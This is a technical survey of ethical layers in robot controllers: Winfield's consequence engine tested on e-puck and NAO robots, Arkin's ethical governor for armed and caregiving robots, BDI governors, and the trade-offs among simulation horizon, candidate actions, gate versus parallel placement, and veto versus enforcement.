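# Building ethical constraints into robot controllers: consequence engines and action evaluators

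## What an ethical layer in a robot controller does

An ethical layer is a module added to a robot's control software to check the robot's next actions against ethical criteria before the robot carries them out. The module predicts how each available action would affect the robot and people nearby, scores the predicted outcomes, and uses the scores to allow, forbid or enforce actions. Ethical layers are part of machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computational systems. The best-known is the consequence engine, which Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* and tested on small wheeled robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England.

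Designers could in principle work out the right behaviour beforehand and build it in, and for a machine on a fixed production line they often can. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain that robots need to check the ethics of their actions while running because, as they enter changing and uncertain surroundings, designers find it increasingly hard to foresee the situations they will meet, let alone the ethics of each possible response.

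### The controller underneath

Most robot controllers fit a pattern of three levels, which differ in how abstract they are and how quickly they work. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, illustrate it with a delivery robot. The top level sets a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level turns that goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom level turns each task into motor actions, such as raising the arm and turning the wrist joint. The ethical layer is a fourth level that checks what the other three propose. Vanderelst and Winfield take this arrangement from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had earlier proposed an ethical governor for military robots.

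The three-level pattern is a simplification. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, notes that "behaviour-based" robots typically have only the equivalent of the bottom level. Where all three levels exist, a harm can be invisible at one level and obvious at another. Turning a wrist joint is harmless in itself, but turning it to open the door of room 221 could hurt someone standing behind the door. The Bristol design therefore evaluates goals and tasks by translating them into the movements they would lead to and checking where those movements end.

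### Why collision avoidance is not enough

Mobile robots that work around people already have safety features. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, list the usual ones: very low speed, flashing lights or alarms, and proximity sensors that stop the robot when something comes close. They point out that these measures rely heavily on people noticing the robot. The measures also guard only against the robot running into someone, so a stopped robot satisfies all of them even if the people around it then come to harm.

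Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the example of a robot rolling towards a deep hole in the ground while a person walks towards the same hole. The robot can sense both the hole and the person, and it has four possible next actions: stand still, turn left, go straight on, or turn right. It stays safe if it stands still or turns left, falls in if it goes straight on, and will probably bump into the person if it turns right.

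A robot with only collision avoidance will stand still or turn left, and the person will fall into the hole. The robot can't call out or catch her arm, so the only action on its list that can help her is to get in her way and bump into her. Collision avoidance misses the danger to her and also rules out that action.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues distinguish between reactive and proactive reasoning. A robot can obey a ban on harming people by doing nothing. To prevent a harm it did not cause, it needs a prediction about the person as well as about itself, and a rule under which inaction can count as the wrong choice. The helpful action must also be among the options it compares. A controller running its own task may never propose moving into someone's path, so Bremner and colleagues let the ethical layer suggest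 actions of its own.

### One pass through the cycle

In the 2014 design, the cycle begins with the object tracker-localiser, which supplies the position of the robot and of everything around it, and the speed and direction of anything that moves. The consequence engine uses these data to set up an internal model, which simulates the robot, its surroundings and the people in them. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, specifies that the simulated robot should run a copy of the real robot's controller, so that it reacts to a simulated obstacle as the real robot would to a real one.

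The candidate actions are the finite set of moves that the layer will compare. There are four in the story. The consequence engine takes one, such as turning left, and runs the simulation for a fixed time, called the prediction horizon, while the simulated person keeps walking. It records where everybody ended up and whether anything collided, then resets the simulation to the starting position and tries the next candidate.

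The action evaluator gives each of these simulated outcomes two danger values, one for the robot and one for the person. The safety/ethical logic then applies a rule to the values. Under the 2014 rule, if the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the logic selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action or actions that would leave the person in the least danger. In the hole example, the person's safety depends on what the robot does, so the logic selects turning right. It sends the result to the controller's ordinary action selection mechanism, which carries it out.

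The loop runs alongside the main controller, and the robot can operate without it. On the 2014 robot, the loop repeated about twice a second, starting over each time with new position data, so a poor prediction did not last long.

Later systems follow the same steps but divide and name the parts differently, and some papers use "consequence engine" for the entire layer. The table shows which names correspond.

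| Step | Winfield and colleagues | Vanderelst and Winfield | Bremner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate candidate actions | Preset list of actions | Robot controller | Robot controller, with a Planner Module when needed |
| Simulate each candidate | Consequence Engine | Simulation Module | Simulation Module |
| Score the outcomes | Action Evaluator | Simulation Module | Simulation Module |
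| Apply the ethical rule | Safety/Ethical Logic | Evaluation Module | Ethical Decision Module |
| Carry out the verdict | Action Selection | Robot controller | Action layer of the controller |

A layer of this kind evaluates actions by their results, so it fits naturally with consequentialism, the family of ethical theories that does the same. Vanderelst and Winfield chose consequentialist ethics as a reasonable place to start because a simulation can test the outcome of an action without the robot committing to it.

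### Internal models and generate-and-test

The idea of mentally testing actions before taking them is much older than the Bristol robots. Blum and colleagues trace it to at least 1943, when Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, and use it to pick the best alternative before a situation arises. The phrase that Winfield and his co-authors quote most often is from John Holland, who wrote in a 1992 essay that an internal model lets a system "look ahead to the future consequences of current actions" without committing itself to those actions. Winfield took the name "consequence engine" from this idea.

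In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described the Tower of Generate-and-Test, a ranking of imaginary creatures by how they produce and test behaviours. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn during their lives, by trial and error. Popperian creatures can test an option internally and discard it if it turns out badly. In Godfrey-Smith's summary of the scheme in *Towers and Trees* (2025), Gregorian creatures, at the top, add social tools, above all language.

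Seven years before his group built the robot, Winfield wrote about the tower in a blog post, *Walterian creatures* (2007). He remarked that the Skinnerian method, learning by trial and error, is fine "providing you don't get eaten while testing a bad course of action". The objection is stronger when a bad trial harms somebody else. A robot that learned about holes by trial and error would have to let some people fall into them. A robot with an internal model can make its mistakes in simulation, which is why Winfield calls it an artificial Popperian creature.

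Engineers had used parts of the idea before. Control engineers have long used "internal models", but these are usually equations for the machine under control and treat its surroundings only as disturbances. Josh Bongard and colleagues had built a four-legged, starfish-shaped robot that simulated its own body, but not its environment, and used the simulation to recover from damage. In 2006, Richard Vaughan and Mauricio Zuluaga had a robot simulate both itself and its environment. Winfield credits them with perhaps the first experiment in which a robot used a model of itself to foresee and avoid unsafe actions. The 2014 robot extended the simulation to another moving agent and added a rule that could put that agent's safety above the robot's own. Christian Blum, then a doctoral student visiting from Berlin, programmed it in the first half of that year.

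### Asimov's laws as a test specification

The two-branch rule resembles Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he set out in order of priority in the short story "Runaround". Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

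Winfield observed that the 2014 rule matches Asimov's first and third laws "remarkably well". The second law did not apply because nobody gave that robot orders. The first law forbids both injuring people and standing by while they come to harm, and these two prohibitions can conflict. In the hole story, the robot can avoid standing by only if it risks an injury, and Asimov's text ranks the laws but not the two halves of the first. The 2014 rule chooses the action with the least predicted danger to the person, which is a reasonable reading of the law but one the engineers had to supply.

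The laws were convenient because, as Vanderelst and Winfield point out, they already concern robots and how robots deal with people, unlike a general theory such as utilitarianism. They also form a strict ranking, which gives experimenters a checklist of behaviours they can observe. A robot that follows the laws must protect itself when no person is at risk and no order requires otherwise. It must obey orders and protect people even when doing so endangers it, and it must disobey an order when obeying would let a person come to harm.

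Winfield and colleagues wrote that no one had seriously proposed making real robots "three-laws safe", and that an ethicist would not have to accept a robot as ethical just because it appears to implement part of Asimov's laws. Bremner and colleagues say that they chose the laws for being familiar and simple, and that the laws are not a viable code of machine ethics. Critics had already objected that the laws can conflict. The laws also give no guidance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

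Outside accounts have been less careful to distinguish a test code from a moral framework. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) treats Asimov's laws as a moral framework in their own right and introduces the Bristol experiments under the heading of "the most straightforward consequential framework", which is more than the experimenters claimed. Tests with such a code can show only that the machinery follows it. Dennis and Fisher report that a mathematical check of one such system confirmed that the robot followed the ranking, but left open whether the ranking matched the values of the people concerned.

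### Safety, compliance and ethical choice

A layer that blocks "bad" actions needs a definition of "bad". Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) gives three possible meanings: unsafe, not allowed by a standard, and unethical. The same simulation can be used to check for all three, so they are easy to confuse.

Physical safety means that nobody gets hurt and the robot does not wreck itself. In one example from Winfield's chapter, there are no people, and the robot has a wall on its left and a hole ahead. In simulation, the robot hits the wall if it turns left and falls into the hole if it goes straight, but it avoids both if it turns right or stands still. The layer passes the two safe actions to the controller, which selects the right turn because it brings the robot closer to its destination. The layer needs no ethical rule here because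 no one's safety conflicts with anyone else's.

Compliance means staying within set rules, such as ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, or the rules of the air. These rules are distinct from ethical principles, and Dennis and Fisher describe earlier work on an uncrewed aircraft whose software reasoned about both. Rules often exist to keep people safe, but following them does not guarantee safety. In an experiment purely about safety, Blum and colleagues counted an action as safe only if nothing would come within 22 centimetres of the robot. If a regulator made that distance a binding rule, the robot at the hole could comply by standing still but would have to break the rule to save the person.

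The kind of ethical choice in the hole story arises when every available action leaves somebody in danger and the robot's software has to rank the harms. Simulation can predict that turning right risks a collision and that standing still ends with a fall, but it cannot establish that the person's fall matters more than damage to the robot. Bremner and colleagues also mention free will, privacy and dignity as things to weigh besides injuries. A robot that blocks someone's path, for example, interferes with her freedom even when it helps her.

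The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicitly ethical systems from explicitly ethical ones and from full moral agents. In Dennis and Fisher's account, an implicitly ethical system behaves well because of how it was designed, without reasoning about right and wrong; a robot that halts before obstacles is a fair example. An explicitly ethical system considers right and wrong when it makes decisions, and the ethical layer is an attempt to build one. A full moral agent can also decide its own criteria of right and wrong, which the Bristol researchers do not claim their robots can do. Because the criteria come from outside the robot, Dennis and Fisher make whoever develops or deploys the system responsible for ensuring that its reasoning is ethical.

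## Deciding where the layer sits and what it may override

An ethical layer can change what a robot does only if its verdict reaches the controller in time. Designers have put the layer in three places. A gate sits between the controller and the motors, and every action of a given kind has to pass through it. A parallel process runs beside the controller and can adjust its choice of action. A distributed design has no separate module, so engineers write ethical criteria into each part of the controller. The placement affects how long the robot has to wait for a check, what it does if the layer crashes, and whether anyone can test the layer on its own. Designers also have to decide whether the layer can only block actions or can impose them too.

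### A gate in front of the weapons

The best-known gate is the ethical governor for armed robots, described in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009). It is named after James Watt's steam-engine governor, which kept the engine running within set bounds. The ethical governor is a bolt-on component between the robot's controller and its actuators, and it intercepts only lethal responses. The paper calls it a deliberate bottleneck that forces "a second opinion" before the robot uses lethal force. If a response fails the check, the governor replaces it with a null response, so the robot does not attack.

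The governor checks a proposed action in two stages. In the first, evidential reasoning, it turns the action, sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the area where the mission allows attacks." In the second, constraint application, it compares these statements with stored rules. Each rule is a record with several fields, shown here with an example from the prototype.

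| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Logical form | Target discriminated AND target close to a cultural landmark |

A rule's type, activity and logical form determine the verdict. The operator can read the origin and descriptions to see why the governor allowed or blocked an attack. The classification field groups the rules under headings such as proportionality, so that the governor can apply them in order. Rules from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

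The governor looks at the prohibitions first. If the logical form of any active prohibition is true, it blocks the attack. It then looks at the obligations, such as an order that enemy convoys must be engaged, and at least one of these has to be true. If F1 to Fm are the prohibitions and O1 to On are the obligations, an attack passes only if:

not (F1 or … or Fm) and (O1 or … or On)

The robot may attack only if a rule requires it and no rule forbids it. It holds its fire if no rule applies, or if any rule forbids the attack, even when other rules require it.

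An attack that passes both tests then goes through a proportionality check. The software searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would disable the target with the least harm to bystanders and buildings. It compares that harm with the amount allowed for a target of that military importance. If every combination would do too much harm, the software blocks the attack.

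When a prohibition blocks an attack, the governor reports the responsible rule to the planning part of the controller, so that the robot or a human commander can replan. If the only problem is that no obligation applies, the robot continues its mission. The governor constrains the people in charge much less than it constrains the robot's controller. People authorise the use of lethal force beforehand, accept responsibility for it, and set how certain the robot must be about a target. An operator can also override a rule by switching it off through the activity field.

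Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. They set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason. In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, even though it predicted that people in the taxi might die.

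These two runs show that the software applied its rules as written, but they did not test whether an aircraft could get the facts right. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that the scenarios supplied the relevant information in advance, on the assumption that the robot can identify targets accurately in war. The figures for weapon effects and acceptable harm were hypothetical, and Arkin and colleagues describe no run in which the governor was late or crashed. In an interview with Weng (2017), published as *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin called the system a prototype to prove the concept and said that his group did not intend it for use in the field.

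### A process beside the controller

The 2014 consequence engine at Bristol ran as a parallel process. The robot acted ten times a second, about five times for every evaluation the engine completed. The robot did not wait for the engine, so a slow simulation could not freeze it, but an action could be under way before the engine had evaluated it. This mattered little because the robot moved at most 10 centimetres a second, or about 5 centimetres between evaluations. At human walking pace, it would have moved about 70 centimetres.

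If the engine crashes, the design lets the robot carry on with its task and its ordinary collision avoidance. In the laboratory, however, Winfield and colleagues reduced network traffic and delays by running the engine and the robot's action selection on the same laptop, which they connected to the robot by WiFi. A laptop failure would have stopped both the engine and the action selection.

The ethical check fails open, meaning that if it stops working, the robot's actions go ahead unchecked. Even when this design works as intended, carrying on has a drawback as well as a benefit, because collision avoidance alone would not save the person at the hole.

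A gate can be made to fail closed. Arkin told Weng that the governor grants or denies permission through a "permission-to-fire" variable. If that variable is false until the governor sets it to true, the robot won't attack if the governor crashes. The 2009 design also includes a suppression message that turns a lethal response into a harmless one. A gate that relied only on such messages would let every action through if the governor stopped sending them, so requiring explicit permission is safer for a weapon.

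Vanderelst and Winfield describe their fourth control layer as a gate, or "just-in-time" checker. In their experiments, however, both robots set off towards their goals immediately. The ethical layer ran about once a second and could override the ethical robot's current target, so it worked more like a parallel process than a gate. The robot moved at 8 centimetres a second, so it could travel only about 8 centimetres in the wrong direction between checks.

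### Criteria in every part of the controller

Arkin's wider architecture also included a distributed element, ethical behaviour control, which gives each behaviour its own ethical constraints. These are meant to make the behaviour's output ethical before it reaches the governor. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that designers could spread the whole ethical layer through a controller in this way. They note that people probably work like this too, using the same mental processes for ethical decisions as for others.

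A philosophical argument also supports spreading the criteria. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis distinguishes constraint-based systems, which confine ethics to a sub-system, from global systems, which treat every decision as an ethical one. If every decision is ethical, a gate will miss those its designers classed as routine. For example, Arkin's governor would never check a non-lethal action, however much harm it did.

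The main argument against a distributed design is that nobody can test its ethics separately. A change to any behaviour might change how the robot treats people, so engineers would have to recheck the whole controller. With a separate layer, they can examine and formally verify that layer on its own.

Even a separate layer may depend on ethical choices made elsewhere. In Vanderelst and Winfield's design, the controller generated a short list of options, including points where the robot could intercept the person. Dennis and Fisher observe that the controller was implicitly using ethical considerations in generating that list. Someone who inspected only the layer would see it pick the best option but would not learn why the list included a helpful one.

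| | Gate | Parallel process | Distributed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Each checked action waits for its verdict | No wait, but the verdict may come after the action starts | No separate wait; each part checks as it works |
| Layer late or crashed | Action stays blocked or goes through, depending on the default | Robot continues without ethical checks | No single module to lose, but no independent check |
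| Inspecting it alone | Straightforward if the controller has no hidden ethical role | Possible, but timing also needs testing | Impossible without examining the controller |

A gate makes more sense for a weapon, because a delayed action is usually better than a wrong one. A parallel process makes more sense for a robot that has to keep moving among people, if its verdicts arrive quickly enough. Designers can also combine the two approaches with distributed criteria, as Arkin did in his architecture.

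### From blocking actions to imposing them

A veto is the mildest form of authority, as in the earlier example of the robot with a wall on its left and a hole ahead. It leaves the robot free to pursue its task and works well as long as at least one good action remains.

Vanderelst and Winfield's layer can also enforce an action. It scores each candidate action for desirability and imposes the highest-scoring one if its score is at least 0.2 above the next highest. Without this margin, small errors in the measured positions could make the robot switch back and forth between two actions with almost equal scores.

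Enforcement makes the layer's mistakes more serious, because a mistaken order can send the robot into somebody's path, while a mistaken veto removes only one option. The 0.2 margin offers little protection against mistaken orders, since a bad prediction can give the wrong action a large lead.

A layer that can enforce its decisions also needs an acceptable action to enforce. Bremner and colleagues put their layer between the controller's task and action levels, so that it checks each task before the robot turns it into movements. The layer runs its own planner only if simulations show that the person would be too close to danger under every proposed task. Keeping the planner in the layer keeps ethical assumptions out of the controller, so the layer and the controller are easier to test separately.

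Arkin's group moved in the same direction when it adapted the governor for health care. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) designed a version for a robot that sits in on sessions between a caregiver and a person with Parkinson's disease. The disease can weaken the facial muscles until the patient's expression goes blank, which makes it harder for caregivers to tell how the patient feels and can strain the relationship. The robot watches the two people and intervenes only when one of its rules requires it.

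The architecture is much the same as before. It turns sensor data into logical statements and compares them with stored rules. The rules now take an if-then form, and each has an added response output field that triggers an intervention. Shim and Arkin drew up six rules from clinical manuals. Four are prohibitions against yelling, foul language, interrupting and being too withdrawn, and two are obligations to stay until the session ends and to keep both people safe. To detect yelling, for example, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes. The rule applies if the patient's voice then stays far enough above that level for long enough.

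The design is meant to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, but five of its six rules concern only the patient's behaviour, and the caregiver appears only in the safety rule. By 2017, Arkin was describing to Weng a version that would also step in when the caregiver yelled.

According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers evaluated the system by showing videos of simulated interventions to people aged 60 or older and asking whether the robot's responses were appropriate. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers* reported plans to use physiological data to detect emotions better. Interviews like these can help make the robot's responses more appropriate, but they can't show whether it improves relationships between patients and caregivers.

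### Governors for reuse

Each governor described so far was built for a particular application. In *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, Cardoso and colleagues (2022) wrote a general-purpose version for BDI agents, which are programs that choose what to do from explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions. It follows a proposal by Dennis and Fisher, who argued that different ethical concerns need different kinds of evidence. A physical simulation can predict a collision, but it helps little in judging a threat to someone's privacy or free will.

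The reusable governor consists of several agents. An execution agent requests advice whenever it reaches an action that the developer has marked as needing ethical reasoning. Evidential reasoners, each responsible for one concern such as safety or privacy, then suggest actions. An arbiter chooses among the suggestions and sends the result back to the execution agent. Developers can reuse the code for this exchange and add only the parts specific to their application.

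The arbiter decides only after every reasoner has replied, so it takes each concern into account. But one crashed reasoner could hold up the decision indefinitely unless the developer adds a time limit.

Cardoso and colleagues tried the system in two simulations. In the first, a robot accompanied a person through a grid with radioactive cells. A safety reasoner gave higher scores to staying close and giving warnings, while an autonomy reasoner gave higher scores to keeping a distance, especially once the robot had been beside the person for more than three steps in a row. The arbiter multiplied each reasoner's scores by an adjustable weight and picked the highest. Giving autonomy more weight led the person into more radiation. Giving safety more weight increased the time the robot spent annoying the person without reducing the radiation, because warnings already scored high enough to be chosen.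 A developer might have expected extra weight on safety to make the person safer, so trial runs are useful even in a simple simulation.

In the second simulation, a smart home detected tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Four reasoners, for safety, law, privacy and reliability, each proposed an action and marked it yes, maybe or no. The arbiter forwarded every action marked yes. If there were none, it forwarded the maybe from the highest-ranked reasoner. In the sample run, only the privacy reasoner marked its action yes, so the home warned the teenager and did not contact the parents or the authorities. If all four reasoners had marked their actions no, the arbiter would have returned an empty result and the home would have done nothing.

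### When the layer vetoes every candidate

When every action is rejected, doing nothing is a sensible response only if it is safe. In the example of a person walking towards a hole, Winfield and colleagues rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The person's danger is 10 if the robot stands still, turns left or goes straight on, and 4 if it turns right and bumps into her. A gate that forbids any action that leaves the person in danger would reject all four. If the robot then stops by default, it produces one of the outcomes the gate forbids.

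Stopping suits Arkin's governor better because the robot can always hold its fire. But the algorithm treats holding fire as harmless and cannot count the people who might die because the robot did not act. This design choice is defensible for an autonomous weapon.

Dennis gives an example of a smart home in which a veto would be disastrous. The home's software scores people's safety at +10, switching on the lights at −1 and people leaving the house at −1. Its rule requires a positive total and also forbids it to intend any negative consequence. During a fire at night, people need light to find their way out, and they have to leave to be safe, so an evacuation scores +8 in total. But if the software counts the steps towards safety as intended, it has to reject the evacuation, because two of those steps have negative scores. The small penalty for leaving the house may be reasonable on an ordinary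 evening, but in a fire it could keep people inside. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues propose a way for software to take in information about its context, so that the parts of its ethical rules that depend on context can change.

Another solution is to rank the bad options and take the least bad. The 2014 Bristol rule does this at the hole. ETHAN, a BDI system for uncrewed aircraft, does the same when its normal plans no longer work. In one scenario, the aircraft could turn left and damage itself and airport equipment, turn right and risk hitting people, or continue and risk hitting a crewed aircraft. Every option broke a rule, so the software compared the most serious concerns each option would violate and turned left.

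A layer that chooses the least bad action will usually produce an answer, but without absolute limits it will approve any harm as long as the alternatives are worse. It also needs a consistent ranking of the actions. In Bremner and colleagues' software, if A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A, there is no best option and the selection rule does not run, so the robot still needs a default.

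Handing the decision to a person works when there is time. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home-support robot could check whether a smoker knows the risks and, if so, let them smoke. A robot at the hole has much less time. The 2014 engine looked ten seconds ahead, so a remote operator would have had at most ten seconds to notice an alarm, understand the scene and reply. If the robot stood still while it waited, a late reply would have the same result as no reply. In an emergency, the robot should start the least bad action while it calls for help, and let the operator change the plan if there is still time.

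## Generating candidate actions and predicting their consequences

The builder of a consequence engine must choose which actions to simulate, then write a simulation that predicts how people will move and react. The Bristol researchers did this in two quite different ways, first on wheeled robots and later on humanoids. In both cases, a second robot served as a proxy human.

### Choosing the candidates

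The 2014 robot, an e-puck, could go straight, avoid obstacles, move to a given point and stop. Winfield and colleagues laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. Each candidate action was a move to one of these 30 points. Some points lay inside the hole, so the robot spent part of every cycle evaluating moves that would make it fall in.

The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, so the grid covered about a quarter of it. If someone were in danger in the rest of the arena, no candidate would take the robot to them. If the outer points lay on the edges of the square, neighbouring points were 20 to 25 centimetres apart, and the best place to intercept someone could be 16 centimetres from the nearest candidate. Every candidate was a destination, so the robot could not consider waiting three seconds before moving off. The engineers used the same candidates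 in every experiment and placed the grid knowing where the hole was, so they would have needed a new grid for a hole in another corner.

Vanderelst and Winfield used a shorter list that changed as the human proxy moved. Their robots were NAOs, small humanoids, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two small tables, A and B, were the possible destinations, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. On each pass, the software predicted the proxy's path and listed five candidates: table A, table B and three evenly spaced points along the path. It then discarded any that the robot could not reach before the proxy did. If the proxy moved slower than half a centimetre a second, the software listed only the two tables.

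Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list with research on human reasoning, in which a model limited to two or three strategies at a time best fitted people's behaviour. A short list does make a robot quicker to respond, but the research doesn't show which actions an engineer should include, and this list has gaps. If a person is standing still in the middle of the room while a loaded trolley rolls towards her, she has no predicted path, so the robot has candidates for going to either table but none for moving between her and the trolley.

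The three points on the path also depend on a single prediction. If she is walking to table A and the software predicts table B, all three points would have the robot block a path she is not taking. The 2014 grid was cruder but did not have this weakness, because its points did not depend on the engine's prediction.

Discarding unreachable points saves time, but which points remain depends heavily on how fast the robot and the person move. The proxy walked at about 3 centimetres a second and the robot at about 8. The proxy needed 20 seconds to reach a point 60 centimetres ahead, and in that time the robot could cover 1.6 metres. A real person walking at 1.4 metres a second would reach the same point in under half a second, while the robot moved about 3 centimetres. The robot would have to discard nearly every interception point and would have no way to help.

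The rule can also discard a point that would have worked. Both NAOs stopped when they came within half a metre of each other, so a robot 30 centimetres short of the point would still have stopped the proxy. This matters most for the last point before the danger, because no later point can replace it. The back-up planner in Bremner and colleagues' layer can help make up for a poor list.

### The simulation budget

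The length of the e-puck's list came from a calculation. Its simulator, an open-source program called Stage, ran at about 600 times real time, and the consequence engine started afresh every half second. In half a second of computing, Stage could therefore simulate 300 seconds of robot movement. Winfield and colleagues set the prediction horizon at 10 seconds, which left time for 30 candidates. In general:

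number of candidates = simulator speed × cycle time ÷ prediction horizon

The table applies the formula to other settings, with the simulator speed fixed at 600.

| Cycle time | Simulated seconds per cycle | Candidates at a 10 s horizon | Candidates at a 20 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 600 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.5 s (as built) | 300 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.25 s | 150 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.1 s | 60 | 6 | 3 |

Doubling the horizon or halving the cycle time halves the number of candidates the engine can compare. The bottom row matches the e-puck, which carried out its actions ten times a second. An engine that had to evaluate each step before the robot took it could compare six candidates, or three with a 20-second horizon.

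In ten seconds, the proxy moved 70 centimetres and the robot could move at most a metre. (The paper also gives the robot's top speed as 1 metre a second, which must be an error, since these distances imply a tenth of that.) A 20-second horizon would have revealed the danger when the proxy was still 1.4 metres from the hole. The extra warning is useful if the robot has far to go. If it needs 12 seconds to reach an interception point, a 10-second forecast is too short. But a longer forecast is less accurate, and with half as many candidates the grid would be coarser, so the robot would be more likely to miss a good position.

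A slower cycle would have allowed more candidate actions. Extending the grid over the whole arena at the same density would take about 120 points, or 1,200 seconds of simulated time, which Stage could run in 2 seconds. The proxy would move 14 centimetres in that time, which is tolerable, but a person walking at normal speed would move 2.8 metres.

The cycle time also sets the latency, the delay between a change in the world and the robot's response, because the engine works from a snapshot taken at the start of each cycle. If a person turns towards the hole just after one snapshot, the change first appears in the next snapshot, half a second later, and the verdict follows half a second after that. Over that full second, the proxy would cover 7 centimetres and a walking person 1.4 metres.

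These figures are a best case, because Winfield and colleagues treated all computing other than the simulation as negligible. The figure of 600 also comes from their 2D simulator with two or three robots, and a simulation of a crowded room would probably run more slowly. The NAO layer avoided the problem by not using a full simulator. It projected the two robots' paths as straight lines at their estimated speeds and checked whether the robots would come within half a metre of each other. This takes very little computing, but it can predict only what an engineer has built into the geometry.

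### Modelling the person

In the e-puck's internal model, the person kept her current speed and heading. The NAO layer first worked out her destination by measuring the angle between the direction the proxy was facing and the direction of each table, then choosing the table with the smaller angle. It then simulated her walking straight there while the robot walked straight to the candidate point. If they came within half a metre of each other, the simulation stopped both. If the person had given an order, the model also assumed that she preferred the robot to obey it.

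Gaze was a dependable clue in the laboratory because the experimenters had programmed the proxy to turn its head towards its destination. People look at other things as they walk. Suppose a woman is walking to table A but looking towards a friend who has called her from near table B. Table A is 30 degrees to the left of her gaze and table B is 10 degrees to the right, so the software predicts that she is going to B. If A is the dangerous table, it predicts that she is safe and the robot carries on with its task. The software would also predict that she was going to A or B if she were leaving the room.

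The assumption that people walk in a straight line fails when an obstacle is in the way. A person walking round a sofa may start off away from the hole and then turn towards it, or start off towards it while intending to turn away. Even the e-puck proxy did not travel in a perfectly straight line, but the engine refreshed its predictions every half second, which reduced the error as the robot got closer.

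The refresh is less useful for checking the assumption that she will stop. The NAO proxy's collision detection made it stop at half a metre, and the robot's model contained the same rule. A person in a hurry would probably step round the robot and carry on towards the danger. The robot cannot learn this in advance from fresh position data, because she gives no sign of how she will react until the robot is in front of her, and by then it may be too late to try something else. The e-puck proxy turned away from obstacles instead of stopping, but in both systems the robot could rescue the proxy because the proxy had been programmed to give way.

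Assuming that people want their orders obeyed is a reasonable default, but they can change their minds. In the NAO experiments, the proxy gave its order at the start of a trial, and the order stood until the trial ended. If a person sends a robot to the kitchen and then smells gas there, she no longer wants it to go, but a detour would still count as disobedience in the model. The robot may also have misheard her, since it received its orders through speech recognition.

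Vanderelst and Winfield accept that the model of the person may be the hardest part of the layer to build, but they argue that it needs to be only as complex as the robot and its job require. Their examples include a shop robot with a model for predicting when to approach a customer, and RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates a person's comfort while lifting them from bed. The argument works best for a robot with one narrow job. A rescue falls outside the robot's usual job, so the model has to predict how people behave when a machine suddenly gets in their way.

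### What the laboratory supplied

Both robots depended on information and equipment that a robot in a home or hospital would not have.

| Input | How the laboratory supplied it | What a self-contained robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading of the person | External motion-tracking system and reflective markers on the proxy | Software that detects and follows people without markers |
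| The robot's own position | The same tracking system | A way to locate itself with its own sensors |
| The hazard | A virtual hole (e-puck) or a table that the experimenters designated as dangerous (NAO) | Software that recognises hazards |
| The surroundings | A pre-programmed world model (e-puck) or two fixed destinations (NAO) | A map that it updates when things move |

The NAO system used four overhead cameras, which reported positions 30 times a second. The e-puck's hole existed only in software, so no sensor on the robot could have detected it. Because the world model was fixed, the e-puck could not respond to changes in its environment. A box added to the arena, for example, would not have appeared in the model. The simulator, Stage, was also too demanding for the robot's small Linux computer, so it ran on a laptop. Winfield wrote on Robohub that "logically it is inside the robot".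 That fairly describes the design, but a robot that carried its own simulator would have had much less computing power available for it.

With on-board sensing, every simulation would start from a less certain position. A table can hide a person from a camera on the robot but not from one overhead. A small error in the person's estimated heading also causes a larger position error the farther she moves. An error of 5 degrees puts the predicted position off by 6 centimetres after the 70 centimetres that the e-puck proxy travelled in 10 seconds. A walking person covers 14 metres in that time, so the same error puts it off by 1.2 metres.

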